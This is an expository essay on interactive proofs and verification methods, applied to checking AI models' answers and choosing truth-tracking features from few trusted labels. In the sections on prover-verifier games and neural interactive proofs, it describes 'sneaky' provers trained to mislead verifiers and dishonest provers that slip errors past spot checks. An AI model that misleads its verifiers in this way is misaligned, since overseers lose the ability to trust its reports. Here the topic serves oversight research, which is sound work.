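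Arithmetic can express whether a player can force a win in a game. In a small example, player one chooses x, then player two chooses y, each 0 or 1, and player one wins if the two are equal. The polynomial xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) equals 1 when player one wins and 0 otherwise. We multiply its values at y = 0 and y = 1 to express "for every y", which gives (1 − x)x. We then add the values of this product at x = 0 and x = 1 to express "there is an x". The sum is 0, so player one can't force a win. For any such game, the result is positive if player one can force a win and zero otherwise, and a prover can confirm it one variable at a time, much as in sumcheck.

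Multiplying raised the degree in x from one to two, and each further "for every" can double it again. After 50 of them the degree could reach 2⁵⁰, and the prover could no longer write down the polynomial. Babai explains that Shamir avoided this by giving the variables new names at regular intervals and adding conditions that each new variable equals the old one, so that no variable passes through more than two "for every" steps. This keeps the degree roughly in proportion to the length of the formula. The totals can still be enormous, so the prover first names a prime and both parties calculate modulo that prime. The prover can't cheat through its choice of prime, because a total of zero is zero modulo every prime.

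The other half of the equality is easier to prove. A program with a polynomial amount of memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time, as it can with lines of play in a game, and calculate the best chance any prover has of making the verifier accept. Every question with an interactive proof is therefore in PSPACE.

These results surprised the people who worked on them. Babai had thought it plausible that interactive proofs did not cover even coNP. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan announced by e-mail that several separate provers could confirm a permanent. The single-prover protocol followed on 13 December and Shamir's result on 26 December. One reason for the earlier doubts was that Fortnow and Sipser had constructed an oracle, a source of answers whose workings cannot be inspected, with which interactive proofs cannot cover coNP. The new protocols avoid this obstacle by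 rewriting the whole computation as a polynomial, which does not work when part of it is hidden in an oracle. Chang, Chor and colleagues later proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (1992) that IP and PSPACE differ for almost every oracle.

### What two separated provers add

A single prover hears every question and can adapt each answer to the earlier ones. Two provers that cannot communicate during the questioning have less freedom, so the verifier can confirm even harder claims. MIP is the class of questions that a verifier can settle by questioning several separated provers, and two are always enough. Babai and colleagues proved that MIP equals NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

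For example, suppose someone claims that three colours are enough to colour a map of 2¹⁰⁰ countries so that no two neighbours share a colour. A short program determines which pairs of countries are neighbours. A full list of the countries' colours would prove the claim, but nobody could store or read it. If the verifier asked one prover for the colours of a few countries, the prover could make up suitable colours as it went along.

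With two provers, the verifier puts all its questions to the first, then picks one of them at random and puts it to the second. If the answers differ, it rejects. The second prover hears only that question and doesn't know what else the verifier has asked, so its answers amount to a fixed table with one answer per question. To be sure of avoiding a mismatch, the first prover has to answer from the same table. If the verifier asks 100 questions and the first prover departs from the table on at least one, the cross-check has at least a 1% chance of catching it. If this happens in each of 1,000 repetitions, the chance that the prover is never caught is at most about 0.004%.

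The two provers have, in effect, committed to a table far too long for the verifier to read. Checking random entries could miss an error, because only one border on the whole map might have the same colour on both sides. The verifier therefore asks the provers to extend their table to a polynomial that has degree one in each variable. To test this, it chooses random lines through the space of inputs and checks that sample values along each line change at a constant rate. A table that passes may still contain a few wrong entries, but it has to agree with a suitable polynomial almost everywhere. The verifier then uses sumcheck to confirm that the total number of violations is zero, taking the values it needs for the final evaluation from the table.

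NEXP contains EXP, so a verifier questioning two provers can also confirm what a program prints in its first trillion steps without running the program or reading its log. The provers could be two copies of the same AI model, because the theorem allows them to agree on any strategy beforehand. Researchers would only have to prevent them from communicating once the questioning starts.

The power of two provers is also better established than that of one. PSPACE might equal P, in which case a single prover would add nothing to what a fast program could work out alone, but NEXP is provably larger than both P and NP. Babai and colleagues note, however, that the verifier tosses coins, so the fair comparison is with fast programs that also toss coins. They could not rule out that such programs can answer every question in NEXP.

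### A convincing prover exists, but who can play it?

All these theorems guarantee completeness, meaning that some honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim. They place no limit on that prover's computing power, and knowing the right answer may not be enough to convince the verifier. Gozon and Tian point out that completeness does not guarantee that anyone knows how to compute the prover's replies, and that training a language model to give correct answers does not automatically train it to prove them. They also note that the messages in these protocols consist of the coefficients of polynomials, which look nothing like the ordinary text that models learn from.

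In the triples problem, the sumcheck verifier would have an easy task, but an honest prover would have to compute a sum over as many as 2⁷⁸²⁴ combinations for its opening message. Heule and colleagues proved that no valid division exists, so they know the opening polynomial equals 0 at both 0 and 1. But the verifier would then ask for its value at a random number such as 7, where it is generally not zero, and their proof does not provide that value.

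## Can a model that knows an answer also prove it?

A prover can know that a formula has no solution and still not know what to send in the sumcheck protocol. Take the four clauses from the small refutation: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". Turning them into a polynomial and adding up its values at y = 0 and y = 1 gives

g(x) = 2x − 2x²

This is 0 at x = 0 and at x = 1, because the formula has no solution. A prover that knows only that the formula has no solution might send the polynomial 0, which has the same two values. The verifier would then pick a random number such as 7 and ask for proof that the remaining sum is 0. The sum is actually −84, so the prover has to defend a false statement. With a large prime, the verifier will almost certainly reject the original claim, even though it is true.

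Anyone can work out g when there are only two variables, but the triples problem has thousands. A prover that can count solutions can still supply every message, though counting seems much harder than answering the original question. Every known interactive proof for the hardest problems in coNP needs a prover that can do more than answer the question.

Proving a "yes" is easier. Suppose a model can always determine whether a network contains 300 mutual friends, but has never identified them. We can remove one person and ask again. We leave that person out if the answer is still "yes" and put them back if it changes to "no". After we have tried everyone, only the 300 friends remain. The same method works for every NP-complete problem (the hardest problems in NP), so a model that can reliably answer such questions can also produce the certificates. Nobody knows a similar method for proving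 a "no".

No method could make the prover fast in every case unless the questions are easy. If an honest prover needed only polynomial time, the verifier could run the prover itself and answer the question alone. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) points out that such a prover for the hardest problems in coNP would give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP. It aims instead for a "competitive" protocol, which ties the honest prover's running time to that of an existing solver. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues built one in 2023 for a solver that represents the solutions to each part of a formula as a compact diagram, and the 2024 paper adds one for the Davis-Putnam procedure, which combines clauses until it reaches a contradiction. *iSMC* (2026) brings interactive certification to a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever reach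 a forbidden state. In all three, the prover is an ordinary algorithm, not a trained model.

### Checking a program by asking it more questions

For some problems, the ability to answer questions is enough to prove the answers. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, studied how to test a program's answer by asking the same program related questions. A procedure that does this is called an instance checker. Williams (2011), in *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound*, defines it as a polynomial-time procedure with coin tosses that can put questions to a program P but cannot look inside it. For every program P and every question x, it has to meet two conditions with high probability:

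- if P answers every question of this kind correctly, the checker outputs the correct answer to x;
- if P answers x wrongly, the checker outputs either "fail" or the correct answer.

The diagram-matching problem from the shuffling protocol has such a checker. Suppose a program reports whether any two diagrams match. If it answers "no" for A and B, the checker runs the shuffling protocol with the program as the prover, each time using it to test whether the shuffled diagram matches A. If it answers "yes", the checker pairs the points one at a time by marking a point in each diagram and using the program to test whether the marked diagrams still match. The checker then checks, without the program, whether the pairing preserves the lines.

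The permanent needs a different method, and *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) describes one that Richard Lipton published in 1989. To check the permanent of an n-by-n table A, we choose a random table R and have the program compute the permanents of A + R, A + 2R and so on, up to A + (n + 1)R. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree n, so these n + 1 values determine it, including its value at t = 0, which is the permanent of A.

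For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), so its permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. If R has rows (5, 1) and (2, 6), the program should return 75, 204 and 397 for t = 1, 2 and 3. For any polynomial of degree two, the value at 0 is three times the value at 1, minus three times the value at 2, plus the value at 3. Here that is 225 − 612 + 397 = 10.

Modulo a prime, each table we query is completely random on its own, even though A is not. A program that is wrong on one 9-by-9 table in a thousand will therefore make a mistake in any of the ten calls with probability at most 1%, whichever table we started from. This assumes that the program is right on most tables. A program that doubled every permanent would return 150, 408 and 794, which combine to give 20, the same wrong answer it gives for A directly. A checker can catch this error by breaking the table into smaller ones, as Lund and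 colleagues did, until only single numbers are left. The program would then return 8 as the permanent of the number 4, which is wrong because the permanent of a single number is the number itself.

*Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (Hirahara, 2015) lists PSPACE, EXP and P^#P as classes whose hardest problems have instance checkers. P^#P contains the questions that a fast program could answer with access to a counting program. Nobody knows whether NP-complete problems have instance checkers. Harder problems can be easier to check because the checker can only give the program instances of the problem it was built to solve. *Nearly Optimal Average-Case Complexity of Counting Bicliques Under SETH* (2020) states that a problem has an instance checker if it has an efficient interactive proof whose honest prover could compute its messages by solving other instances of the same problem.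 *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems* reports that provers with the power of PSPACE can prove everything in PSPACE, so a program that solves the hardest PSPACE problems can compute its own proofs. A program that only decides whether solutions exist has no known way to compute the messages in sumcheck.

Unlike a prover, a program also has no memory of earlier questions. Its answers form a fixed table, like those of the second prover in the two-prover protocol, which allows checking to extend beyond PSPACE to EXP. An AI model's answers would also form a fixed table if researchers put every question to a fresh copy and fixed its random choices in advance.

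But the checker is guaranteed to give a useful answer only if the program is right on every question of the relevant kind. A model may know the answer to x and still get "fail" because it makes mistakes on the related questions.

### Proofs that a feasible machine can produce

In a doubly-efficient proof, the honest prover runs in polynomial time, so it doesn't need unlimited computing power. It does little more work than the computation itself requires, and the verifier does far less. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced these proofs in 2008 for computations that can be written as a circuit with many simple gates working in parallel.

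The gates form layers, and each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The prover states the output, and the protocol then works downwards:

1. The verifier treats the values in a layer as points on a polynomial, as it did with the logical formula, and holds a claim about this polynomial at one random point.
2. That claim is a sum over pairs of gates in the layer below, so the two parties run sumcheck on it.
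3. Sumcheck leaves the verifier needing two values from the polynomial of the layer below. The prover supplies them, and the verifier merges them into a single claim at a new random point.
4. They repeat this for every layer until they reach the input, which the verifier can read for itself.

A circuit with 1,000 layers of a billion gates each has a trillion gates. A gate's address takes about 30 bits, so sumcheck over pairs of gates takes about 60 rounds per layer, or 60,000 short rounds altogether. The verifier never sees the trillion intermediate values, but it needs the wiring to follow a simple pattern, because reading a full list of the connections would take as long as the computation. According to *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014), the prover in this protocol may take longer than the plain computation by a factor that grows like the logarithm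 of the computation's size, which is about 40 for a trillion gates. A 2013 version by Justin Thaler reduced this to a constant factor.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) summarises which computations these methods cover. The 2008 protocol works for polynomial-size circuits whose number of layers grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input length. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum later gave protocols with a fixed number of rounds for any computation that takes polynomial time and uses less memory than its input occupies. Neither result covers a long calculation that must be done step by step and needs a lot of memory.

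Every problem on this list is in P, so a feasible machine could answer it without a proof. Doubly-efficient proofs therefore reduce the computation a checker needs for each label far more than they widen the set of questions it can verify. They could help a researcher with a laptop check a result from somebody else's data centre. They cannot confirm that a hard formula has no solution, unless someone finds a fast way to solve such formulas.

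### Training a model to prove its answers

Even when a fast honest prover exists, a language model has to learn to act as one. Amit and colleagues call a model self-proving if it gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. People write the verifier by hand and prove that its soundness error is at most δ. The model is self-proving with error ε if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least 1 − ε over questions drawn from a given distribution.

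Such a model must also be accurate, as Gozon and Tian show in a short proof. Let c be the probability that the model's answer is correct. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability at most 1 and a wrong one with probability at most δ. The total probability of acceptance is therefore at most c + (1 − c)δ, which is no more than c + δ. Since it is also at least 1 − ε, we get

c ≥ 1 − δ − ε

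If the verifier accepts 96% of a model's answers and its soundness error is 1%, we can conclude without an answer key that at least 95% of the answers are correct.

The bound applies to the model's answers as a whole, but someone collecting labels also needs to know what fraction of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose a model can prove only 1% of its answers and the other 99% are false claims, each of which passes with probability 1%. Then about half of the accepted answers are false. Repeating the protocol until the soundness error is one in a million would reduce that fraction to about one in ten thousand. The soundness error therefore has to be smaller when the questions are harder for the model.

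Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In one, transcript learning, they run an honest prover, record conversations that the verifier accepts, and train the model to reproduce the prover's part. If no fast honest prover exists, it may be possible to start with a proof and build a question to fit it. For instance, one can multiply some primes, add 1, and keep the result if it is prime. This gives a prime p and the factors of p − 1, which might be very hard to find from p alone. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns specific to how they were built instead of a general skill.

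The other method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no recorded proofs. The model tries to prove its own answers, and training makes the attempts that the verifier accepts more likely. If the model never succeeds at the start, it has nothing to learn from. Long messages are a problem for transcript learning. Under simplifying assumptions that real neural networks do not satisfy, the researchers prove a bound on the number of examples it needs, and the bound grows with the square of the number of tokens the prover sends.

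They tested both methods on greatest common divisors. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) gives the example of 92 and 78, whose greatest common divisor is 2. The proof is the pair −11 and 13, because −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. Any number that divides both 92 and 78 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 2. The verifier checks the sum and that 2 divides both 92 and 78, so its soundness error is zero.

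The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, working with numbers up to 10,000. On 1,000 new pairs, it did as follows:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof | Correct answers among the unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 97% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 95% |
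| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 65% |

The right-hand column follows from the other two, since every answer with an accepted proof is correct.

After ordinary transcript learning, the model gave the right answer almost every time but could prove it only three times in five. Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding common divisors, also yields the proof with a little extra bookkeeping, so complexity theory does not explain this gap. Verifier feedback narrowed it slowly. In one run, the share of proved answers rose from 40% to 79.3% over four million training steps. Showing the model the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm worked much better and took only 100,000 training steps. Models trained this way also proved answers for pairs of numbers that needed more steps of the algorithm than the training examples had shown, so they were not simply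 copying the algorithm up to the length they had seen.

The experiment is a modest test of the idea. The model learns to write a certificate, which is a proof sent in a single message, and the verifier asks no questions. Amit and colleagues note that their definition also covers models that write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, which a computer can check line by line. Their training methods also need a separate model for each kind of question. Paradise lists a single prover that can satisfy many verifiers as a goal for future work.

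Training on a verifier's verdict has since become common as "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", which Lambert and colleagues used in November 2024 to train the Tülu 3 language models. But Paradise observes that these verifiers have rarely been provably sound. Without a proven bound on its soundness error, a verifier's acceptance can be used as a training reward but can't be trusted as a label.

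### When the verifier is also a neural network

Writing a sound verifier requires an exact definition of a correct answer, and many questions have none. Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games in 2021 to avoid this requirement by training both the prover and the verifier as neural networks. The prover sends one message, and the verifier learns from labelled examples when to accept. Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to larger language models in 2024, with provers that were helpful or "sneaky". The helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool, although their main aim was to produce solutions people could follow.

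Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found a weakness in the 2021 design. The players can reach an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy alone, without having a valid proof system, and a valid proof system may not be an equilibrium. Their own game allows many rounds of questions and makes the verifier commit to its strategy first, so the verifier has to prepare for a prover that knows this strategy and looks for the best response to it. They also score the verifier on its worst performance on any question instead of its average performance. They prove that, under these rules, the approximately best outcomes for the verifier are exactly the valid interactive proofs, but they do not prove that training will find one.

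The first test of the game used pairs of graphs with about ten points each. Verifiers that could question the prover over several rounds learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. The benefit was largest for verifiers too weak to solve the task alone. In the single-message game, the verifier did not improve because it could not ask the prover anything.

The second task was to judge whether a Python program met a written specification. The researchers took correct solutions to coding problems and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into some of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. After eight rounds of training, the protocols with one or two provers and several rounds of questions improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. The two-prover version also had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged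 on all ten attempts. But some of the advantage may have come from the training procedure, because the verifier working alone also became much more accurate when the researchers replaced some of its guesses with the correct answers during training.

Hammond and Adam-Day say that their method does not guarantee safety. It also does little to reduce the need for trusted labels, because estimating the verifier's reliability requires labelled examples. On questions beyond those examples, a capable prover may find arguments that are new to the verifier. Training can encourage this, because it rewards the prover for misleading the verifier.

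*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a human verifier who questions a fully trained model about its answer and sometimes makes mistakes. An earlier version of this approach, by Zhang and Sedoc in 2025, assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds. Both assumptions can fail with a real person, who may get tired or be persuaded.

### What accepted and rejected proofs are worth as labels

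The experiment on common divisors shows that rejected proofs would make poor "false" labels. After ordinary transcript learning, 97% of the answers that the model could not prove were correct. Even after the best training, about two thirds of the unproved answers were correct. A proof may be rejected because the answer is wrong, because the answer is right but has no known proof, or because the model made a slip in writing the proof down. Trusted false statements have to come from altering accepted answers, for example by stating that the formula with four solutions has five.

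Labels collected this way are correct, but they are not a fair sample of what the model knows, because they come only from questions on which the model can justify its answer. A candidate feature might track whether the model can prove a statement instead of whether the statement is true. It would be high for the accepted statements and low for the altered ones, so it would fit every label. It could still be wrong on questions where the model knows the answer but has no proof, and the labels would not reveal those errors.

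Soundness partly solves this problem, because it does not depend on who supplies the proof. Researchers can choose the questions before they know which ones the model can prove, then get the missing proofs from a stronger model or a specialised program. For common divisors, Euclid's algorithm would supply a proof for every pair that the small transformer answered correctly but could not justify. Those pairs are useful for distinguishing "true" from "I could prove this", because the model's answers are true but it could not prove them. For harder questions, this approach works only if another prover can prove what the model under study cannot.

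## How few trusted answers are enough to choose between candidate features?

The common-divisor pairs can separate "true" from "I could prove this" because the two features disagree on them. Researchers can find questions where any two candidate features disagree without using labels, by computing both features on a large collection of statements. They need trusted answers only for those questions.

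*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives an example in which every labelled photo of a cow has grass in the background and every labelled photo of a camel has sand. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds both fit all the labels, but one labelled photo of a cow in the desert tells them apart. Lee and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers to fit the same labels while differing on unlabelled images, then used a few extra labels to choose between them. In one experiment, a single label was enough if they picked the image on which the classifiers disagreed most. Labelling 32 randomly chosen images also worked.

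Truth probes can have the same problem. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, Alice is an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half of the probes trained without labels learned her answers instead of the truth. A few labeled questions about companies would expose such a probe, even though a thousand about animals would not.

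### How many labels it takes to separate two candidates

Suppose we have k candidates, and one of them, T, is always right. Each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. We compare T with a rival on n questions where the two disagree, and keep whichever matches more labels. Every answer is true or false, so each label supports exactly one of them. T can fail to win only if at least half of the n labels are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the probability of this to

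exp(−n(1 − 2e)²/2)

T has k − 1 rivals, so the probability that it fails against any of them is at most k − 1 times as large. To keep this below d, it is enough to have

n ≥ 2 ln((k − 1)/d)/(1 − 2e)²

With d = 0.01, the formula gives these numbers of labels for each pair:

| Candidates | 5% of labels wrong | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 26 | 231 |
| 8 | 17 | 37 | 328 |
| 1,024 | 29 | 65 | 577 |

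These numbers are conservative. For eight candidates, summing the exact probabilities shows that 5 labels per pair are enough at a 5% error rate and 21 at a 20% error rate. Going from eight candidates to 1,024 less than doubles the number of labels per pair, which supports Burns's guess that a list of that length would be manageable. The total is also modest, because each comparison in a knockout contest removes one candidate. Eight candidates therefore need seven comparisons and at most 119 labels at a 5% error rate. If the labels are always right and each question splits the remaining candidates in half, three labels are enough, which matches the log₂ 8 bits in Burns's calculation.

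The error rate in the formula is the rate on the questions where the candidates disagree, which can be very different from the overall rate. Suppose people label a large set of statements and get 99% of them right. A feature that tracks what people say and one that tracks the truth disagree only on the other 1%, where every label is wrong. Collecting more of these labels would only strengthen the case for the wrong feature. Seventeen answers that people could check but not find themselves would be more useful for choosing the right feature than a million of their opinions.

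The number of labels needed also depends on which statements researchers label. If two features disagree on one statement in a thousand, researchers who pick statements at random need about 17,000 labels to get 17 that help them choose between the features. Lee and colleagues prove a bound for randomly chosen statements that has the same form as the one above, but replaces 1 − 2e with the difference between the error rates of the best and second-best candidates. When the candidates rarely disagree, that difference is very small, so the bound is very large.

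Small numbers of labels also work in practice when no candidate is perfect. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, studied how to choose among ready-made classifiers in 26 tasks. Their method starts by treating the classifiers' combined prediction as a provisional answer, then repeatedly requests the label expected to reveal most about which classifier is best. It found a classifier within 1% of the best accuracy with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 over 80% of the time. Starting from the consensus would be riskier with truth-like features, because several of them might share the same human misconceptions.

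### Following a disagreement to the end of a game

Researchers can sometimes settle a disagreement without a label for the disputed question. One way is to use a selector, a procedure that finds the right answer by questioning several sources, at least one of which is always right. Hirahara defines a selector for two sources and requires it to run in polynomial time and succeed with probability at least 2/3, which repetition can increase.

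Games show how this works. Take a chess position with at most 40 moves left, counting both players' moves, and 30 legal moves at every turn. If we count a draw as a win for Black, exactly one player can force a win from any position. Suppose that feature A indicates that the player to move can win and feature B indicates that the opponent can. We can find out which is right as follows:

1. We compute both features for each of the 30 positions that the next move could produce.
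2. The player to move can win only if at least one of these positions is lost for the opponent. A should therefore mark at least one of them as lost for the opponent, and B should mark none.
3. If a feature's answers break this rule, it has contradicted itself and cannot always be right, so we reject it and accept the other.
4. Otherwise there is a position that A marks as lost for the opponent and B marks as won. We move to that position and repeat the procedure, with the roles of A and B exchanged.

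The game ends after at most 40 moves, and the rules determine who has won. One feature is wrong about this final position, so the other is the one that is always right, and its answer about the original position is correct. The procedure takes about 1,200 queries to each feature (40 × 30), although there are more than 10⁵⁹ possible lines of play. The only outside information it needs is the result of a finished game, which anyone who knows the rules can check.

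The same idea gives a trusted "no" to the question of whether a network contains 300 mutual friends. Suppose A's answer is yes and B's is no. We use A's answers to remove people one at a time, as before. If 300 mutual friends remain, A was right. If not, A's answers are inconsistent, so B must be right that no such group exists. This counts as proof only because we assume that one of the two features is always right. A single model's failure to list 300 mutual friends would not prove that there are none.

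With more than two candidates, we group them by their answer to the disputed question and compare one from each group. We drop the loser and repeat until all remaining candidates give the same answer. For eight candidates, this takes at most seven comparisons.

### Which problems have selectors

Hirahara proves that this kind of descent works for any problem in which a fast program can compute each answer from the answers to shorter questions of the same kind. Every PSPACE-complete problem (one of the hardest in PSPACE) therefore has a selector that needs no coin tosses. No problem outside PSPACE has such a selector.

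Selectors that toss coins also exist for every EXP^NP-complete problem. EXP^NP is the class of questions that an exponential-time program can answer if it can also consult an oracle for NP. It contains NEXP, the class that two separated provers can handle. A smaller problem illustrates the method. Suppose a formula has at least one solution, and we read each solution, a string of zeros and ones, as a binary number. Two features disagree about whether a particular digit of the largest solution is 1. We ask each feature for every digit of the largest solution, then put the larger of the two resulting numbers into the formula. If it is a solution, the feature that gave the smaller number was wrong; otherwise, the feature that gave the larger one was.

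In the EXP^NP version, the solution can have 2¹⁰⁰ digits, too many to read, so Hirahara has each source extend its digits to a polynomial, as the two provers did for the colours of the map. Comparing the polynomials at random points shows whether two long blocks of digits differ, so we can find the first difference by halving the block 100 times. Sumcheck then tests whether the larger number is a solution, with the source that gave that number as the prover.

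A selector has an easier task than an instance checker, because one of its two sources is always right. Any instance checker can therefore serve as a selector, by using A's answer if A passes the check and B's if A fails. The reverse is probably not true, because Hirahara shows that EXP^NP-complete problems have selectors but no instance checkers unless EXP^NP equals NEXP. NP-complete problems also have selectors but no known instance checkers.

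Hirahara developed selectors for a problem that resembles the one Burns described. Some programs work only if someone supplies a few correct bits of advice. With three bits, there are eight possible versions of the program, and at least one is right. A selector can find the right answers without the advice by questioning the versions. Questioning the candidate features could supply the bits that Burns wanted in the same way. But this works only if the questions break down into smaller ones that we can eventually check. Nobody has such a breakdown for the question of whether someone has tampered with the cameras. In debate between AI models, a person judges the final, smallest question instead of checking it against fixed rules.

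### A feature that is right 99% of the time

The assumption that one candidate is always right is very demanding. Suppose A is the feature we want, but it is right on only 99% of positions and its errors are independent. The probability that all 1,200 of its answers are right is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 6 in a million.

When the player to move can win, A can safely miss some of the winning moves as long as it recognises one. But when the player to move is losing, all 30 answers have to be right, because one mistake would make it look as if a winning move existed. The path alternates between these two situations, so A still needs about 600 correct answers, and its chance of avoiding a contradiction is at most about 1 in 400. The rival will probably contradict itself too, in which case we learn only that the assumption was false.

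One remedy is to ask fewer questions. If a strong chess program suggested which move to follow at each step, we would need only about 40 answers from each feature, and A would get all of them right with probability 67%. But we would then depend on the program to find the moves that expose a mistake. For permanents, Lipton's method can correct occasional errors by combining answers to random questions, but it relies on a polynomial that connects the questions, and chess positions have no obvious equivalent.

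Researchers can also look for contradictions before they start, without knowing who wins any of the games. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes such a test for Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human. The test uses 400,000 positions and compares the engine's evaluations before and after a forced move or its own recommended move. It also compares positions with their mirror images. A contradiction shows that at least one evaluation is wrong, but an engine could pass every comparison and still be consistently wrong.

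### When no candidate is always right

If neither feature is always right, the game descent can still expose an error in one of them, but it doesn't show that the other is right about the original position. In effect, A's answers determine one player's moves and B's answers determine the other's. A strong player can beat a weak one from a losing position, so a feature can win the descent even if its original answer was wrong.

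The vote over labels has a similar weakness, since one candidate will match the most labels even if all the candidates are wrong. Researchers can therefore also require the winner to match nearly all the labels. If 5% of labels are wrong, a feature that is always right would fail to match six or more of 17 labels only about once in 8,000 times, so a winner with that many mismatches is almost certainly not the feature they want. The test can't detect a feature that is wrong only on questions without labels.

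Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, look for the better of two imperfect models instead of requiring a perfect candidate. A learner can query both models but cannot see how they work. Finding the true answer to a question is expensive. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking one prediction may require a laboratory to make and image the proteins. Two competing provers help the learner, and at least one is honest.

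The better model must be right on most of the questions where the two disagree. If one model makes at least twice as many errors as the other, the better model is wrong on less than a third of these questions. Trusted answers to about 83 of them, chosen at random, are then enough to identify the better model with 99% confidence. If the worse model makes only 10% more errors, about 4,060 are needed.

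Disagreements may be too rare for the learner to find by random sampling, so the provers help to find them. One prover states how many disagreements there are in the whole set of possible questions and how many are in each half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and the other prover points to it. They repeat this within that half, and so on, until one question is left, which the learner checks by running both models. For 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, this takes 100 rounds. Once the learner has a reliable total, it picks a random number up to that total, say 5,000, and asks for the 5,000th disagreement. It confirms the reply by having the provers count the disagreements that come before it.

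The provers also report the true answers to the sampled questions. The first time their reports differ, the learner finds the true answer itself, and from then on it uses only the reports of the prover that was right. It therefore queries the ground truth at most once, however many disagreements it samples. For any chosen ε above zero, the protocol can find a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, with a small probability of failure. With only one prover, comparable accuracy would require the true answers to almost all possible questions.

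Canetti and colleagues also prove that some of these conditions are necessary. The learner must be able to choose which question to check. Suppose two models differ on a single question that makes up one millionth of the cases, and the learner receives only random labelled examples. A dishonest prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if the other model were right. The learner can't tell which prover is lying until that question turns up, which takes about a million examples. The same limit applies if the learner can choose questions but knows how common each one is only from random samples.

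Another lower bound concerns the provers' running time. If the models are black boxes that differ on a single question, finding it can require querying them on a large share of all possible questions. The search can be slow even when the provers have full descriptions of the models. For any logical formula, one model could return "true" for exactly the solutions in which x₁ is true, and the other for exactly those in which x₁ is false. These models differ if and only if the formula has a solution, so a learner that can reliably pick the better one learns that a solution exists. Fast provers for every such pair of models would therefore give a fast method for deciding whether formulas have solutions. The provers can be fast in special cases, for example when each model depends on only a few known parts of its input.

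The guarantee depends on one prover being honest, although Canetti and colleagues note that such protocols often seem to work when both provers only want to win. The learner must also be able to make the one query. For example, a laboratory can test a disputed protein prediction if someone pays for the experiment. If two provers disagree about a question that nobody can check, the learner cannot tell which one is honest.

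## When is it enough to check a long computation in a few places?

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices of 10,000 by 10,000 takes a trillion multiplications by the usual method. Checking someone else's answer takes only about six billion, using a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. Given matrices A and B and a claimed product C, the verifier does the following:

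1. It writes down a column r of 10,000 random zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r and compares the two columns it now has.

If C is the true product, the columns always match. One round takes only 300 million multiplications, because it multiplies a matrix by a single column three times, and each of those takes 100 million.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims it is C, which has 51 in place of 50. If r is (0, 1), the verifier computes A(Br) = (22, 50) and Cr = (22, 51), so it rejects. If r is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and it misses the error. It also catches the error with (1, 1) and misses it with (0, 0), so a random choice among these four vectors catches it with probability one half.

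The chance of catching a wrong product is always at least one half. Suppose C has a wrong entry in row i and column j. For any choice of the other entries of r, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes the discrepancy in row i, so at most one of the two values can hide the error. Twenty rounds take six billion multiplications and reduce the soundness error to 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. Drawing each entry of r from a million values instead of two reduces it to one in a million in a single round.

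Even a person could use this test on small matrices. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives an example that assumes how much effort each task takes. In it, five random checks meet the targets for both accepting false claims and rejecting true ones, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same effort does not. More checks are not always better for a human verifier, because each one is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

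### One wrong step in a billion

Freivalds's test relies on a special property of matrix multiplication: a random combination of columns is likely to reveal an error in any one of them. For other computations, the prover could supply a log of every step, and the verifier could pick steps at random and check that each follows from the ones before. If 1% of the steps are wrong, checking 459 of them at random will find at least one error with 99% probability.

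A dishonest prover can change one digit at one step and carry on correctly from there, so that every other step passes. If one step in a billion is wrong, checking 1,000 random steps will find it with probability one in a million. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule against J requirements. One random check exposes a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J. If the schedule violates only one requirement, the organiser needs about 4.6J random checks to find the violation with 99% probability, which is more work than checking all J requirements once.

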